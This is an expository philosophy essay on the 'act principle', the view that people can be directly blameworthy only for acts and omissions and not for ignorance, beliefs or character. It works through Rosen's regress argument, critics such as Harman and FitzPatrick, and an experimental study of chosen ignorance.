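# Whether Only Acts, and Not Mental States Such as Ignorance, Can Be Direct Objects of Moral Responsibility

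## What it means to be directly responsible for something

The act principle is the thesis that a person can be directly responsible only for what she does or fails to do. On this view, nobody is directly blameworthy for being ignorant, holding a vile belief, feeling envy or having a cruel character. A person who deserves blame for any of these deserves it because of some act or omission that led to it. Much of the current argument about when ignorance excuses wrongdoing relies on the principle. Its critics think that some states of mind are blameworthy in their own right.

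In *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, Clarke states the principle that we can be "directly blameworthy only for actions or omissions to act". Most of these words have a technical use.

In this debate, to be responsible for something is to be open to praise or blame for it. The literature is mostly about blame, partly because, according to the entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think blameworthiness, unlike praiseworthiness, exposes a person to sanctions. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped the usual view of blame as a family of responses, such as resentment, indignation and guilt, which he called reactive attitudes. A person is blameworthy when such a response would be fitting, whether or not anyone feels or voices it. In a 1988 book that Fischer (1991) reviewed, Michael Zimmerman, a leading defender of the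 view that blame starts with knowing wrongdoing, drew a related distinction between the inner judgement that someone is worthy of blame and her being a proper target of open blaming.

Responsibility in this sense differs from causal responsibility. Someone who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch has caused it, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. Responsibility in this sense also differs from duty. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before anything has gone wrong, which means that she must protect them, not that she is to blame for anything.

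The distinction between responsibility and wrongness matters most for what follows. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, a set of notes for a planned paper, Rosen (1999) gives the example of a kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar. She acts wrongly, but that doesn't settle whether she is responsible for acting wrongly, and learning about her disorder may well make our indignation fade. Rosen calls any fact that defeats the normal presumption of responsibility an excuse, which removes the blame without making the act less wrong.

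### Original and derivative responsibility

A person is directly, or originally, responsible for something when her responsibility for it does not depend on her being responsible for anything else. She is indirectly, or derivatively, responsible for something when she is responsible for it only because she is responsible for something else.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, retells Rosen's example of a man who goes berserk on a drug and destroys his hotel room. His responsibility cannot begin with smashing the furniture, but he may still be blameworthy for the damage through being blameworthy for taking the drug. The 1999 notes contain an earlier, more detailed version, in which Gus hits an old lady who has jostled him on the subway while he is on a drug that destroys self-control and heightens aggression. If Gus is a blocked novelist who took the drug on purpose to find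 out what depravity is like, he is responsible for the assault. If somebody drugged him against his will, he may well have an excuse. The assault and Gus's state of mind during it are the same in both cases, which differ only in how he came to be drugged.

Swallowing the pill voluntarily would not make Gus blameworthy for its effects if he had reasonably mistaken it for aspirin, because he would not have been at fault for taking it. Even when an act is blameworthy, the agent is not to blame for everything it causes. Some philosophers require that the agent foresaw the result, or at least the risk of it, while others require only that she could reasonably have foreseen it.

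*Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick 2008) contrasts a bank robber who shoots a teller with a doctor who gives the wrong medicine out of ignorance. We can blame the robber for the shooting without looking into his past. The doctor's responsibility for the harm is derivative if it comes from her earlier failure to learn the relevant medical facts.

Writers define the distinction between original and derivative responsibility slightly differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* defines it by time. Responsibility is original if the person meets all the conditions for it at the moment in question, and derivative if she fails to meet one of them then but met it at some suitable earlier moment. This usually gives the same result as asking whether responsibility for one thing depends on responsibility for another, but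 the act principle concerns dependence. Dependence requires more than being responsible for both things. On a view that Clarke attributes to Harman, a person who does wrong because of a false moral belief is blameworthy for the act only if she is also blameworthy for the belief, yet the blame for the act need not come from the blame for the belief. Both may have a common source, in which case her responsibility for the act would still be original.

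Nearly everyone in the debate assumes that derivative responsibility must always lead back to an original instance of responsibility. Clarke reports a doubt that Rosen once raised about this. Children become responsible by degrees, with no sharp first moment, so perhaps there can be derivative responsibility without an original instance, just as "there can be chickens even if there was no original chicken". Both writers set the doubt aside, and the arguments about ignorance proceed as if there is always an original instance.

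Another doubt is whether derivative responsibility adds anything. Holly Smith, whose 1983 paper on culpable ignorance began much of this discussion, now thinks it does not in one important class of cases. In her example, as described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of *Perspectives on Ignorance from Moral and Social Philosophy*, a person pays no attention in a first-aid class and later fails to use the right technique on someone who is choking. Smith holds that this person is to blame for the inattention but not for the botched rescue. The reviewer found her argument persuasive but was still somewhat inclined to think the person is to blame for both.

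### What a person might be responsible for

An act is something a person does, such as pouring coffee or signing a letter. Deciding to sign the letter is also an act, though it involves no bodily movement. An omission is a failure to do something, typically something the person could or should have done. Clarke argues that most omissions are not acts. The name "act principle" is therefore a little loose, because the principle covers both acts and omissions. An event is anything that happens, including the collapse of a bridge that nobody brought down. A mental state is a condition that a mind is in, such as believing, wanting, intending or being afraid. A disposition is a standing tendency to act, think or feel in some way when the occasion arises. A person can have a disposition even when it is not active, as an irritable man does while he sleeps. Character traits such as arrogance and kindness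 are made up of dispositions.

The line between an act and something that merely happens in a person is not firm, and where to draw it is a problem in its own right. Clarke counts a driver's failure to keep her attention on the road as an omission to act. But Rudy (whom other writers cite as Rudy-Hiller) argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that noticing and recalling are not actions, so failing to notice or recall is not an omission to act either. Whether some lapses of attention are candidates for original blame under the act principle could therefore depend on where the line is drawn.

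In this literature, ignorance is the lack of a true belief rather than the lack of knowledge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a case of Rosen's that supports this definition. Dorfman buys arsenic to poison his wife from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. This time the powder really is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman did not know that it was arsenic, since he had no good reason to trust the chemist, but he is no less to blame because he correctly believed that it was.

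A person can lack a true belief in three ways, and Harman has a case for each.

- **False belief.** Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing that it is sugar.
- **No belief.** Alice spoons cyanide into Bob's coffee and thinks it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She has no false belief about the powder, because she has not settled on a belief at all.
- **A belief not brought to mind.** A doctor believes that she should check patients' charts for allergies. On this occasion she forgets, and prescribes an antibiotic that kills the patient.

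Because of these differences, Anne has an excuse if she is not to blame for her mistake, but Alice has none. We can blame Alice without first asking how she came to be unsure, and Harman notes that Rosen concedes this about such cases in a later paper. Harman concludes that if anything excuses, it is a false belief that would make the act permissible if it were true. The forgetful doctor has no such belief about the chart. This removes one argument for excusing her, but it does not prove that she is blameworthy, and Harman does not say that it does.

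Some philosophers would deny that the doctor is ignorant. They would say she has a dispositional belief, one that would come to mind if something prompted it, and lacks only the occurrent belief, the conscious thought. Rudy counts the lack of an occurrent true belief as ignorance so that the term covers forgetting, and this report uses the term the same way.

Ignorance can also be of facts or of moral truths. Anne is ignorant of a fact about the powder, while a slaveholder who knows all the facts about his slaves' lives but thinks slavery permissible is ignorant of a moral truth. Whether both kinds of ignorance excuse in the same way is one of the main things Rosen and his critics disagree about.

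### Three principles of different strength

The claim that blame is for acts can mean at least three things.

- **The blanket principle.** Only acts and omissions can be objects of responsibility, whether original or derivative.
- **The act principle.** Only acts and omissions can be objects of original responsibility.
- **The knowing-act principle.** Only acts and omissions that the agent believes, at the time, to be wrong can be objects of original responsibility.

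The act principle follows from each of the other two and is weaker than both. The blanket principle and the knowing-act principle do not imply each other. Someone might accept the knowing-act principle but reject the blanket one, holding that ignorance is blameworthy whenever it results from a knowing wrong. Someone else might accept the blanket principle but reject the knowing-act one, holding that we can blame people only for acts, whether careless or deliberate.

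Hardly anyone in this debate defends without qualification the principle that only acts can be direct objects of moral responsibility. Zimmerman's 1988 book comes nearest. According to Fischer, Zimmerman holds that we are "substantially" responsible only for our volitions, the acts of will that he thinks cause our actions, and that luck in the consequences makes no difference to how culpable we are. Two people who will the same wrong are then equally culpable even if only one of them carries it out, which Fischer finds somewhat counterintuitive. But Zimmerman also allows in the book that people can be responsible for certain sorts of ignorance, so he does not exclude mental states altogether.

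Several philosophers defend the knowing-act principle. Rosen writes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act" (quoted in Rudy), meaning an act that a person does against her own judgement, at the time, of what she ought to do. Robichaud (2025), reviewing Zimmerman's *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, describes a similar thesis there, that all blameworthiness is rooted in "witting wrongdoing". Carl Ginet and Neil Levy have advanced versions of the same argument, and philosophers call the group volitionists. Levy goes further than the others. He agrees that awareness of wrongdoing is necessary for blame, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he holds that not even akratic wrongdoers are blameworthy, because either they are ignorant after all or luck undermines their responsibility.

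The knowing-act principle combines the act principle with a separate claim, that direct blame for wrong conduct requires awareness of its wrongness. Clarke finds the act principle "rather plausible" but rejects the second claim. He thinks people are often directly blameworthy for what they do unwittingly, when they had the capacity to realise that it was wrong and could reasonably be expected to. So the act principle alone does not lead to the volitionists' conclusion that we blame each other far too much.

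Philosophers who reject the act principle differ over which states people can be directly responsible for. Harman holds that people can be directly blameworthy for false moral beliefs. James Montmarquet says the same of beliefs that show intellectual irresponsibility, such as overconfidence. Holly Smith, drawing on Angela Smith's account of responsibility, extends direct blame to bad desires and other attitudes people did not choose, and FitzPatrick briefly suggests that people may be directly blameworthy for vices. Rudy thinks people can be directly responsible for ignorance itself, because they can have a kind of direct control over it that volitionists overlook.

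### The object of blame and its ground

The object of blame is what we blame a person for, and its ground is whatever makes it fitting to blame her. Suppose a man refuses to lend his sister money. She has no reason to blame him if he cannot spare it, but she does if he refuses because he enjoys watching her worry. His enjoyment makes the blame fitting, yet she may be blaming him only for the refusal.

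Strawson's essay is largely about grounds of this kind. He thought that we respond to the quality of other people's wills towards us, which is why we resent an injury done out of contempt in a way that we don't resent the same injury done by accident. Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, makes this connection strict by claiming that an agent's responsibility supervenes on her mental states at the time of the action, meaning that her responsibility cannot differ unless those states differ. This claim is about what determines how responsible she is, and does not by itself imply that she is responsible for the states themselves.

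A defender of the act principle can accept that motives matter. Volitionists even insist that blame has a mental ground, since they hold that original blame requires the belief that one is doing wrong. So the fact that cruelty makes an act worse doesn't count against the principle. The critic needs a case in which a mental state is blameworthy and there is no act to blame the person for. Suppose the brother enjoys his sister's worry but lends her the money at once and never shows what he feels. If she finds out years later and resents him, she cannot be resenting a refusal. The defender has to say that her resentment is misplaced, that it is really a low opinion of him and not blame, or that he did something earlier to make himself like this. None of these replies is absurd, but the third is a guess about his past, and she would probably resent him without making that guess.

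People ordinarily blame one another for both ignorance and emotions, and the act principle faces a different difficulty with each. Ignorance can often be traced to an earlier act or omission, such as a surgeon's failure to check a chart, but that failure may also have been unwitting. The question of blame then arises again for whatever led to the failure, and it is not obvious where this regress ends. An emotion may not result from any such act or omission. A man who feels a flash of contempt at a colleague's stammer may have done nothing, then or earlier, to cause the feeling, but he may still think he owes an apology.

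Character is an even harder case, because traits begin to form in childhood, before a person is fully responsible for anything. A review of *Perspectives on Ignorance* quotes Zimmerman as "quite willing to admit" that merely having a morally objectionable trait makes a person blameworthy for having it. But he denies that she is responsible for it unless it originated in willing wrongdoing. If someone can be blameworthy for a trait without being responsible for it, "blameworthy" and "responsible" have different meanings, and it is less clear how much the two sides disagree.

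## The argument that blame for ignorance must trace back to an act

Zimmerman and Rosen both argue that blame for ignorance, where anyone deserves it, traces back to an act that the person believed at the time to be wrong. They start from the common view that ignorance can be an excuse. Zimmerman (1997), in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance*, uses the case of Perry, who accidentally injures Doris while trying to save her from a wrecked car. Nobody forced Perry to act, so any excuse he has must be his ignorance. We would reject that excuse if we thought he was to blame for his ignorance, and the argument is about what would have to be true for him to be to blame for it.

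Rosen gave his fullest version in the 2004 paper "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility". The argument has four premises.

1. **The excuse premise.** A person is blameworthy for a wrong she does from ignorance only if, and only because, she is blameworthy for the ignorance.
2. **The source premise.** She is blameworthy for the ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission for which she is blameworthy.
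3. **The uniformity premise.** The earlier act or omission has to meet the same conditions for blame as any other.
4. **The awareness premise.** Anyone who does wrong without consciously believing, at the time, that all things considered she should not do it acts from ignorance.

Suppose that someone is blameworthy for a wrong act. If she consciously believed that she should not do it, the act was akratic. If she didn't, then by the awareness premise she acted from ignorance, by the excuse premise she is blameworthy for that ignorance, and by the source premise she is blameworthy for some earlier act or omission that led to it. By the uniformity premise, the same reasoning applies to that earlier act or omission. Since her life contains only finitely many acts, this tracing back must end, and it can end only at an akratic act. *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness* quotes Rosen's statement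 of this point, "Our first sin must be a knowing sin". So every blameworthy wrong act is either akratic or the result of an akratic act.

The argument depends on the words "only because" in the excuse premise. Without them, it would still show that every blameworthy act has a knowing wrong somewhere in its history, but not that the blame for the later act comes from that wrong. Including them implies that a wrong act that isn't akratic can never be an object of original responsibility. If no state of mind can be one either, the only remaining candidates are akratic acts and omissions.

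### Duties to find out

Rosen supports the excuse premise with ordinary cases. In Rosen's 1999 notes, a walker called Ed strays onto private land without knowing it. Ed is to blame for trespassing if there were clear signs along the boundary and he was careless about looking for them, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them. He could have checked the municipal office's record of the boundaries before he set off, but Rosen thinks an ordinary walker doesn't have to do that much research.

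Rosen then supposes that somebody has put a detailed map in Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could now find out just by opening the bag, but he is still not to blame, because he has no reason to think the map is there. By contrast, an expert who has to make a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something extremely hard to discover. Rosen therefore asks whether the person did what morality required of someone in that position, not whether they could have known or how easily.

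In the 2004 paper, Rosen calls these requirements procedural epistemic obligations. They are duties to take steps that leave a person properly informed before she has to act. Harman quotes his examples, which include asking certain questions, taking careful notes and stopping to think. *知識と有責性* ("Knowledge and Culpability"; 山口 2018), a Japanese survey of the debate, also mentions watching the road while driving, and seeking advice and taking it seriously before starting a war. Rosen doubts that anyone could write a full code of such duties, and sets the standard at what a person of ordinary prudence would do.

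Procedural obligations are all duties to do or refrain from doing something. Such an obligation is "not itself an obligation to know or believe this or that". A driver who watches the road properly and still fails to see a cyclist has done her duty, even though she lacks the belief that watching the road was meant to produce.

Breaking a procedural obligation is the usual way to commit what Holly Smith called a benighting act. In her 1983 paper she observed that cases of culpable ignorance involve a sequence of acts in which a person first fails to improve her knowledge, or damages it, and later does wrong because of the resulting ignorance. A new gym employee who throws away the instruction booklet unread commits a benighting act if he later injures a customer by pressing the wrong button. Smith's definition applies whether or not he realised what he was risking. Neil Levy, as 山口 notes,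 uses the term only for acts in which a person knowingly and freely passes up a chance to improve her knowledge. The regress arises because many benighting acts in Smith's sense do not meet Levy's definition.

### The surgeon

Rosen's main example is a surgeon who orders a transfusion of type A blood for a patient whose blood is type B. Surgeons normally double-check the chart at this point, but she forgets. *Negligence is not ignorance* (Trofimov 2022) discusses a version in which the patient's record is correct, up to date and within easy reach. Most people would blame the surgeon and would not accept "it just didn't occur to me" as an excuse.

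1. She does wrong in ordering type A blood, but she does not know that the patient is type B. The order is therefore not akratic, and she is blameworthy for it only if she is blameworthy for not knowing his blood type.
2. Not knowing his blood type is a state she is in and not something she does. She is blameworthy for it only if it results from a blameworthy act or omission. The obvious candidate is her failure to check the chart, which breaches a procedural obligation.
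3. She did not decide to skip the check. The chart never crossed her mind, so at the moment when she should have been checking it she was unaware that she should. By the awareness premise she omitted the check from ignorance, and she is blameworthy for the omission only if she is blameworthy for this lapse.
4. The lapse is not an act either, so we have to look for an earlier failure that led to it. If she tends to forget charts, she should have asked a colleague to remind her.
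5. Suppose she thought that morning that she ought to ask for a reminder, and didn't because she found it embarrassing. That omission was akratic, and the regress stops there. She is originally responsible for not asking, and derivatively responsible for the lapse, the missed check, her ignorance of the blood type and the transfusion.

If asking for a reminder never occurred to her, we have to look for a still earlier failure. If she had no reason to expect that she would forget, there is no such failure, and she is not to blame for the transfusion at all. Trofimov borrows Rosen's phrase "doubly derivative" to describe the structure of her responsibility. Responsibility for the transfusion depends on responsibility for the ignorance, which depends on responsibility for whatever caused the ignorance.

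### How far the excuse extends

If the argument covered only factual ignorance, it would not affect whether most serious wrongdoers are blameworthy, since they usually know the facts. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, extends the excuse premise to moral ignorance, such as that of an ancient slaveholder, and tentatively to ignorance of what one has most reason to do.

The last extension makes the largest difference. In the 1999 notes, a woman called Bonnie elbows aside a parent who has been waiting in the rain with two children, and takes the taxi that stopped for them. When the parent confronts her a week later, Bonnie says she knew she had no right to the cab. She had considered the family's interests and decided that they didn't count for much. Rosen argues that she acted from ignorance, although this looks like a clear case of knowing wrongdoing. The family's interests count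 for a great deal, so Bonnie is mistaken about their weight, which is a kind of ignorance. She was not akratic, because she acted on her own judgement of what she had most reason to do.

Rosen admits that this is "highly tendentious". Caring little about other people is not obviously the same as believing that they matter little. A smoker, for example, may believe that her health matters greatly and still find that she doesn't care about it. But if Rosen is right about Bonnie, anyone who does wrong wholeheartedly does it from ignorance, and the only wrongdoers who don't are those who act against their own overall judgement.

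### What the act principle contributes

Of the four premises, the act principle supports only the source premise. If only acts and omissions can be objects of original responsibility, and ignorance is neither, then blame for ignorance must ultimately come from an act or omission. Rosen argues that a belief can't be an original object of blame because it isn't voluntary, but "simply happens in me or to me", and Zimmerman similarly thinks that nobody directly controls whether she is ignorant. The regress depends on the act principle only as it applies to ignorance, so someone could accept all four premises and still think that people are directly blameworthy for envy.

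The source premise is hard to deny in the surgeon's case. A colleague might give a patient the wrong blood because somebody has falsified the chart, even though he checked it twice. Both surgeons would be ignorant of the same kind of fact, but only she would seem to be to blame, and the difference lies in what each of them did.

The source premise is easier to doubt when the ignorance is moral and convenient. Building on work by Michele Moody-Adams, Harman considers people who profit from an unjust practice and fail to see that it is wrong because they do not want to see it. She believes such a person may be blameworthy for his false belief even if he has broken no procedural obligation, though she grants that this is controversial. She expects Rosen to reply that this is blame for believing, and that believing is something that happens to a person. But that reply relies on the act principle,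 so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle because of such cases.

Rejecting the source premise allows blame to begin with the ignorance itself. A philosopher who keeps that premise can still avoid Rosen's conclusion by rejecting or restricting another one. Without the excuse premise, the surgeon can be directly blameworthy for failing to check the chart even though she did not realise she was failing to do so, which is roughly Clarke's view of such cases. Blame then begins with an omission, as the act principle requires, and the ordinary verdict on her stands. Without the uniformity premise, we can blame people for careless thinking under less demanding conditions than for other wrongs, as FitzPatrick does when he appeals to vices such as arrogance and laziness. Harman's view suggests that the excuse premise holds at most for ignorance of facts, and not for moral ignorance. If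 so, the slaveholder loses his excuse, while the surgeon may keep hers.

The awareness premise also matters a great deal in the surgeon's case, because she has known since her training that she should check charts but wasn't thinking of it. Zimmerman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, defends the premise by first claiming that a person cannot intend to heed or defy a belief she is not thinking of. She therefore cannot deliberately act on it or in spite of it, so it plays no role in her reasons for acting. But he thinks she is culpable only if her belief that she is doing wrong does play such a role.

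Critics argue that unconscious beliefs can also play a role in our reasons. Someone who goes to the park because she wants a break may also be going because it is a nice place and her friends are often there, without thinking about either. In the encyclopedia's moral example, Susan wants to fit in with her libertarian friends and consciously concludes that she need not pay her taxes, but unconsciously still believes that not paying is wrong. It seems fair to blame her. These cases make it plausible that an unconscious belief can be enough for knowing wrongdoing, but they apply less well to the surgeon. Susan acts despite a belief she has suppressed, whereas the surgeon's belief about charts seems to have had no influence on what she did that day.

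### Uncertainty and forgetting

Alexander Guerrero objects to the excuse premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be directly blameworthy for going ahead, even if she does not believe it is wrong and is not at fault for being unsure. He appeals to a moral principle that we should hold back when we don't know what harm we might do.

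Harman's case of Alice supports the same objection. Alice cannot tell whether she is giving Bob sugar or cyanide, and despite this ignorance she is originally responsible for poisoning him.

A defender of the regress can reply that Alice is not ignorant of anything that matters. She knows that she has an even chance of killing Bob and presumably knows that she should not take that chance, so her act may well be akratic. The reply works less well for another kind of agent Harman describes, who is unsure whether her act is wrong. A manager might know exactly how a round of dismissals will affect her staff but be unable to decide whether it would be unjust. If she goes ahead, she is not acting against her judgement, because she hasn't made one. Nor does she have a false belief that would make the dismissals permissible if it were true. Harman thinks a person like this may be directly blameworthy,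 unless she has another excuse or has no option she is sure is permissible. The defender could say that the manager at least believes it wrong to act despite such doubts, but she may be unsure about that as well.

Harman concludes that Rosen cannot simply divide wrongdoing into the ignorant and the akratic. He would need every wrong act to be either akratic or the product of a false belief that, if true, would make the act permissible, and many wrong acts are neither. Her objection is compatible with the act principle, since we blame both Alice and the manager for acts, Alice for spooning in the powder and the manager for dismissing her staff.

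Other philosophers have asked how little awareness might be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proposal by Nelkin and Rickless that a person can be responsible for an unwitting wrong if she was aware of doing something that risked making her forget. On their view, the surgeon could be to blame if she took phone calls before the operation knowing that they might distract her, even if she never judged that she ought to stop. Robichaud (2014) argued that it is enough to believe one has sufficient reason to refrain, whether or not the reason is decisive. Levy's *Culpable Ignorance* (2016) defends the stricter requirement against him, arguing that we can reasonably expect people to take an opportunity to learn more only when they judge that they ought to. The two disagree about what we can fairly expect of a person given how things look to her, but both trace blame for ignorance to something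 she failed to do.

Harman points out that the forgetful doctor does not falsely believe that she may skip the chart. The same is true of the surgeon, and the point extends to procedural obligations in general. Someone who forgets to take notes or ask for a reminder rarely believes that it is fine not to. If only false beliefs excuse, Rosen has given no reason why such a failure cannot be an object of original responsibility. The regress could then stop at the first such failure, which for the surgeon could be not checking the chart.

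Harman anticipates the reply that a forgetful person has a general, implicit belief that she is doing nothing wrong. Volitionists cannot easily give this reply. If the surgeon can be excused by a belief she isn't thinking about, it is hard to see why her belief that she should check charts cannot count against her just because she isn't thinking about it. Trofimov goes further than Harman and denies that the surgeon is ignorant at all. On her account, a person is ignorant of a fact only if she lacks reasonable internal access to it, and it is fair to expect a surgeon to use what she already knows.

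### From akrasia to scepticism

Even if all four premises are true, they show only where blame has to begin, and many people might still deserve it. To reach scepticism, Rosen adds the claim that we can never be confident that a wrong act was akratic or resulted from an akratic act. He concludes that confident blame is never justified, not that nobody is blameworthy. Zimmerman and Levy claim instead that ignorant wrongdoing very rarely begins with an act the person knew was wrong.

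Rosen's claim depends on how hard it is to tell akrasia from two similar conditions. In one, a person loses confidence in her better judgement at the last moment and talks herself into thinking that the tempting option is reasonable. In the other, she has the relevant moral knowledge but fails to call it to mind. FitzPatrick's real example of the first is Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who committed research fraud. Poehlman told a court that altering data had come to seem the right thing to do, because the people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries. If that was true, he acted from temporary ignorance, but he also had a self-interested reason to say it in court.

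FitzPatrick considers this the weakest part of the argument. He says he often knows perfectly well, while eating his third helping of ice cream that week, that he should not be eating it. Feeling guilt or shame during an act is good evidence of akrasia, though not infallible, since people can feel guilty about things they do not believe to be wrong. Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, accepts for the sake of argument that all blame begins with akrasia but still rejects Rosen's conclusion, partly because the same doubts would lead to a much wider scepticism, including about who deserves praise.

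These replies are convincing against Rosen's claim about knowledge, but they do not show that the surgeon is blameworthy. In the example she forgot the check, so we already know that she did not skip it knowingly. FitzPatrick also sees this and regards the akrasia requirement as the more serious challenge.

Zimmerman returned to the argument at book length in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022). He asks whether ignorance absolves people who unwittingly contributed to a tragedy, and answers that all blameworthiness is rooted in knowing wrongdoing, a view he calls "pretty radical". In his 2025 review, Robichaud explains that this "origination thesis" is radical mainly because most ignorance plausibly does not begin in knowing wrongdoing, in which case many everyday judgements of blame are mistaken. Robichaud ranks Zimmerman among the view's most prominent defenders, but according to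 the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers think that something must have gone wrong in an argument that excuses so many ordinary wrongdoers. That is some evidence against the argument, but not a refutation. Zimmerman points out that people seldom ask how a wrongdoer came to be ignorant before they blame him, and that they ought to if the origin of ignorance matters at all.

### Whether the agent is blamed once or twice

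Suppose again that the surgeon knew she should ask for a reminder and did not. Everyone in the debate can agree that she is to blame for that. Holly Smith asks whether the surgeon is also to blame for the transfusion. Smith's current view of the student who ignored the first-aid class implies that the surgeon is to blame only for the benighting act of not asking, and that her ignorance excuses the transfusion. On the more common view, she is to blame for both, because ignorance that is her own fault does not excuse her.

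The role of luck makes the first answer attractive. A second surgeon might skip the reminder just as knowingly and also forget the chart, but have a patient who happens to be type A. The two surgeons behaved equally badly, and it seems odd to say that one has an additional wrong to answer for because of a patient's blood type. But it also seems odd to tell the injured patient that nobody is to blame for the transfusion itself. If Smith is right, the excuse premise is too permissive for both Rosen and his critics, because it allows someone who is to blame for their ignorance to be blamed for the later act as well.

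In *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, Yates (2025) considers a kind of case in which a person is culpable for her ignorance because of a benighting act. She could foresee the later wrong, but not how her ignorance would lead to it. Yates argues that she can be culpable for the later wrong without any appeal to culpable ignorance. If so, her blame for that wrong could trace directly to the benighting act, and her ignorance would not need to be blameworthy.

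Psychologists have tested whether people think that chosen ignorance excuses. Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, ran three online experiments with 201, 395 and 194 participants. In one of their stories, Taylor, the head of a farm supplies company, approves a profitable fertiliser that turns out to kill bees, birds and rodents. A new study has shown the danger. In two versions Taylor does not know about the danger, either because a research report fails to mention the study or because the report mentions it without its findings and Taylor decides not to look into it. In the other two Taylor knows, either from the report or from looking up the study. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible Taylor was for the harm to wildlife. The regression estimates from the first two experiments imply these average ratings:

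| What the executive knew | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, report omitted the study | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Ignorant, chose not to look | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Knew from the report | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Knew from looking into the study | 9.4 | 9.1 |

Participants in the first experiment also thought that an executive who chose not to look was more likely to have suspected the harm. In the second experiment the researchers therefore told people how likely the ignorant executive thought the harm was, either 20 or 50 per cent. The gap in ratings between chosen and unchosen ignorance shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9. In the third experiment every executive was ignorant and thought the harm 50 per cent likely, but the researchers varied whether the executive would have launched the product even after learning the truth. Executives who would have launched it received ratings about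 1.2 points higher on average. Chosen ignorance still made a difference, but less for these executives than for those who would have stopped.

Kirfel and colleagues take the results as evidence against the hypothesis, which they attribute to Smith's 1983 paper, that ignorance always excuses the later act, however the ignorance arose. The results are weaker evidence than they suggest. Participants rated how responsible the executive was for the harm, not how blameworthy, and some may have been thinking of causal responsibility. That would help explain the average rating of 6.2 for someone who had read a report that left the danger out. Participants were also not asked to rate the decision not to look at the study, so those who blamed Taylor only for that decision could express this only in their rating for the harm.

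## The difference between acts and things that happen in a person

Rosen rules out direct blame for beliefs because a belief, in the phrase Harman quotes, "simply happens in me or to me". This assumes that whatever we might blame a person for is either something she does or something that happens to her. Whether a belief is something that happens to her depends on what makes something an act.

### Three tests for an act

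In his 1971 essay "Agency", Donald Davidson proposed that a person acts when what she does is intentional under some description. A woman who empties a cup of coffee into the sink, thinking that it is cold tea, does not intentionally pour away coffee, but she does intentionally empty the cup. Emptying the cup and pouring away the coffee are the same event, so pouring away the coffee is her act. If someone jogs her elbow and the coffee spills, nothing she does is intentional under any description, and the spill is something that happens to her.

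Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a movement is an act depends on whether the person guides it while it is going on, not on what caused it. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he imagines a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal to his accomplices in a robbery. This intention makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the drink spills, but he does not spill it on purpose. A person can guide a movement without constantly intervening, as a driver coasting downhill guides the car as long as she is ready to brake or steer. The widening of a person's pupils in dim light serves a purpose, but it is not an act because she does not guide it.

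In *Involuntary Sins*, Adams (1985) offers a test of direct voluntary control. He criticises the act principle and thinks people can be to blame for unjust anger, but he needs the test to explain the sense in which anger is involuntary. Something is directly within a person's voluntary control if she would do it right away if and only if she fully tried, chose or meant to do it. A paralysed man cannot lift his arm however hard he tries, so lifting it fails the "if" half. Someone with hay fever sneezes without trying, so her sneezing fails the "only if" half.

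The word "fully" deals with weakness of will. A soldier who "tries" to stand his ground but runs away out of cowardice has not fully tried, so his running does not show that he was unable to stay.

None of the three philosophers discusses all the cases in the following table, and some of the answers are debatable.

| | Intentional under some description? | Guided by the person? | Under direct voluntary control? |
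|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sneezing | No | No | No |
| Deciding to sign a letter | Yes, as making up one's mind | Unclear, since it is over at once | Only in an extended sense |
| Imagining a beach | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, perhaps even in a daydream | Yes, if deliberate |
| Judging that it is raining | Perhaps, as settling a question | Unclear, though the thinking before it is | No |
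| Believing that it is raining | No | Not obviously | No |
| Not making a phone call | Yes if she refuses, no if she forgets | Yes if she refuses, no if she forgets | Making the call was, in both cases |

Deciding is hard to classify. Nobody can intend to decide to sign a letter, because someone with that intention has already decided. But a person can intend to make up her mind about the letter, and that is enough to meet Davidson's test. Adams says that choosing is "itself the controlling, rather than an object of control", though he allows that we might call it voluntary in an extended sense. Defenders of the act principle need an allowance like this. Zimmerman, for example, thinks that responsibility begins with acts of will, which would be awkward if acts of will failed the test for being voluntary.

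Judging resembles deciding in some ways. A woman can look out of the window to settle whether it is raining, and when she judges that it is, she has done what she set out to do. But once she sees the rain, she can't settle that question as she likes, whereas she could have decided either way about the letter. If judging is nevertheless an act, the act principle allows direct blame for it. A man could then be originally responsible for judging that his neighbours are inferior, and derivatively responsible for the resulting belief. Rosen would presumably reply that the judgement wasn't voluntary. That reply adds a requirement of control to the requirement that the object of blame be an act.

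A different difficulty is that tests for acts leave out unwitting omissions, which the act principle is supposed to include. Someone who forgets to phone her mother does not intentionally fail to call, and she does not guide her failure. Adams's test implies that she had control over whether she called, because she would have called right away if she had tried. It does not follow that she voluntarily failed to call. Adams calls inattention to detail "a voluntary omission", but he also says that we voluntarily do only what we know we are doing, and inattentive people often do not know they are being inattentive. The main issue about forgetting is whether control that a person never thought of using is enough for blame.

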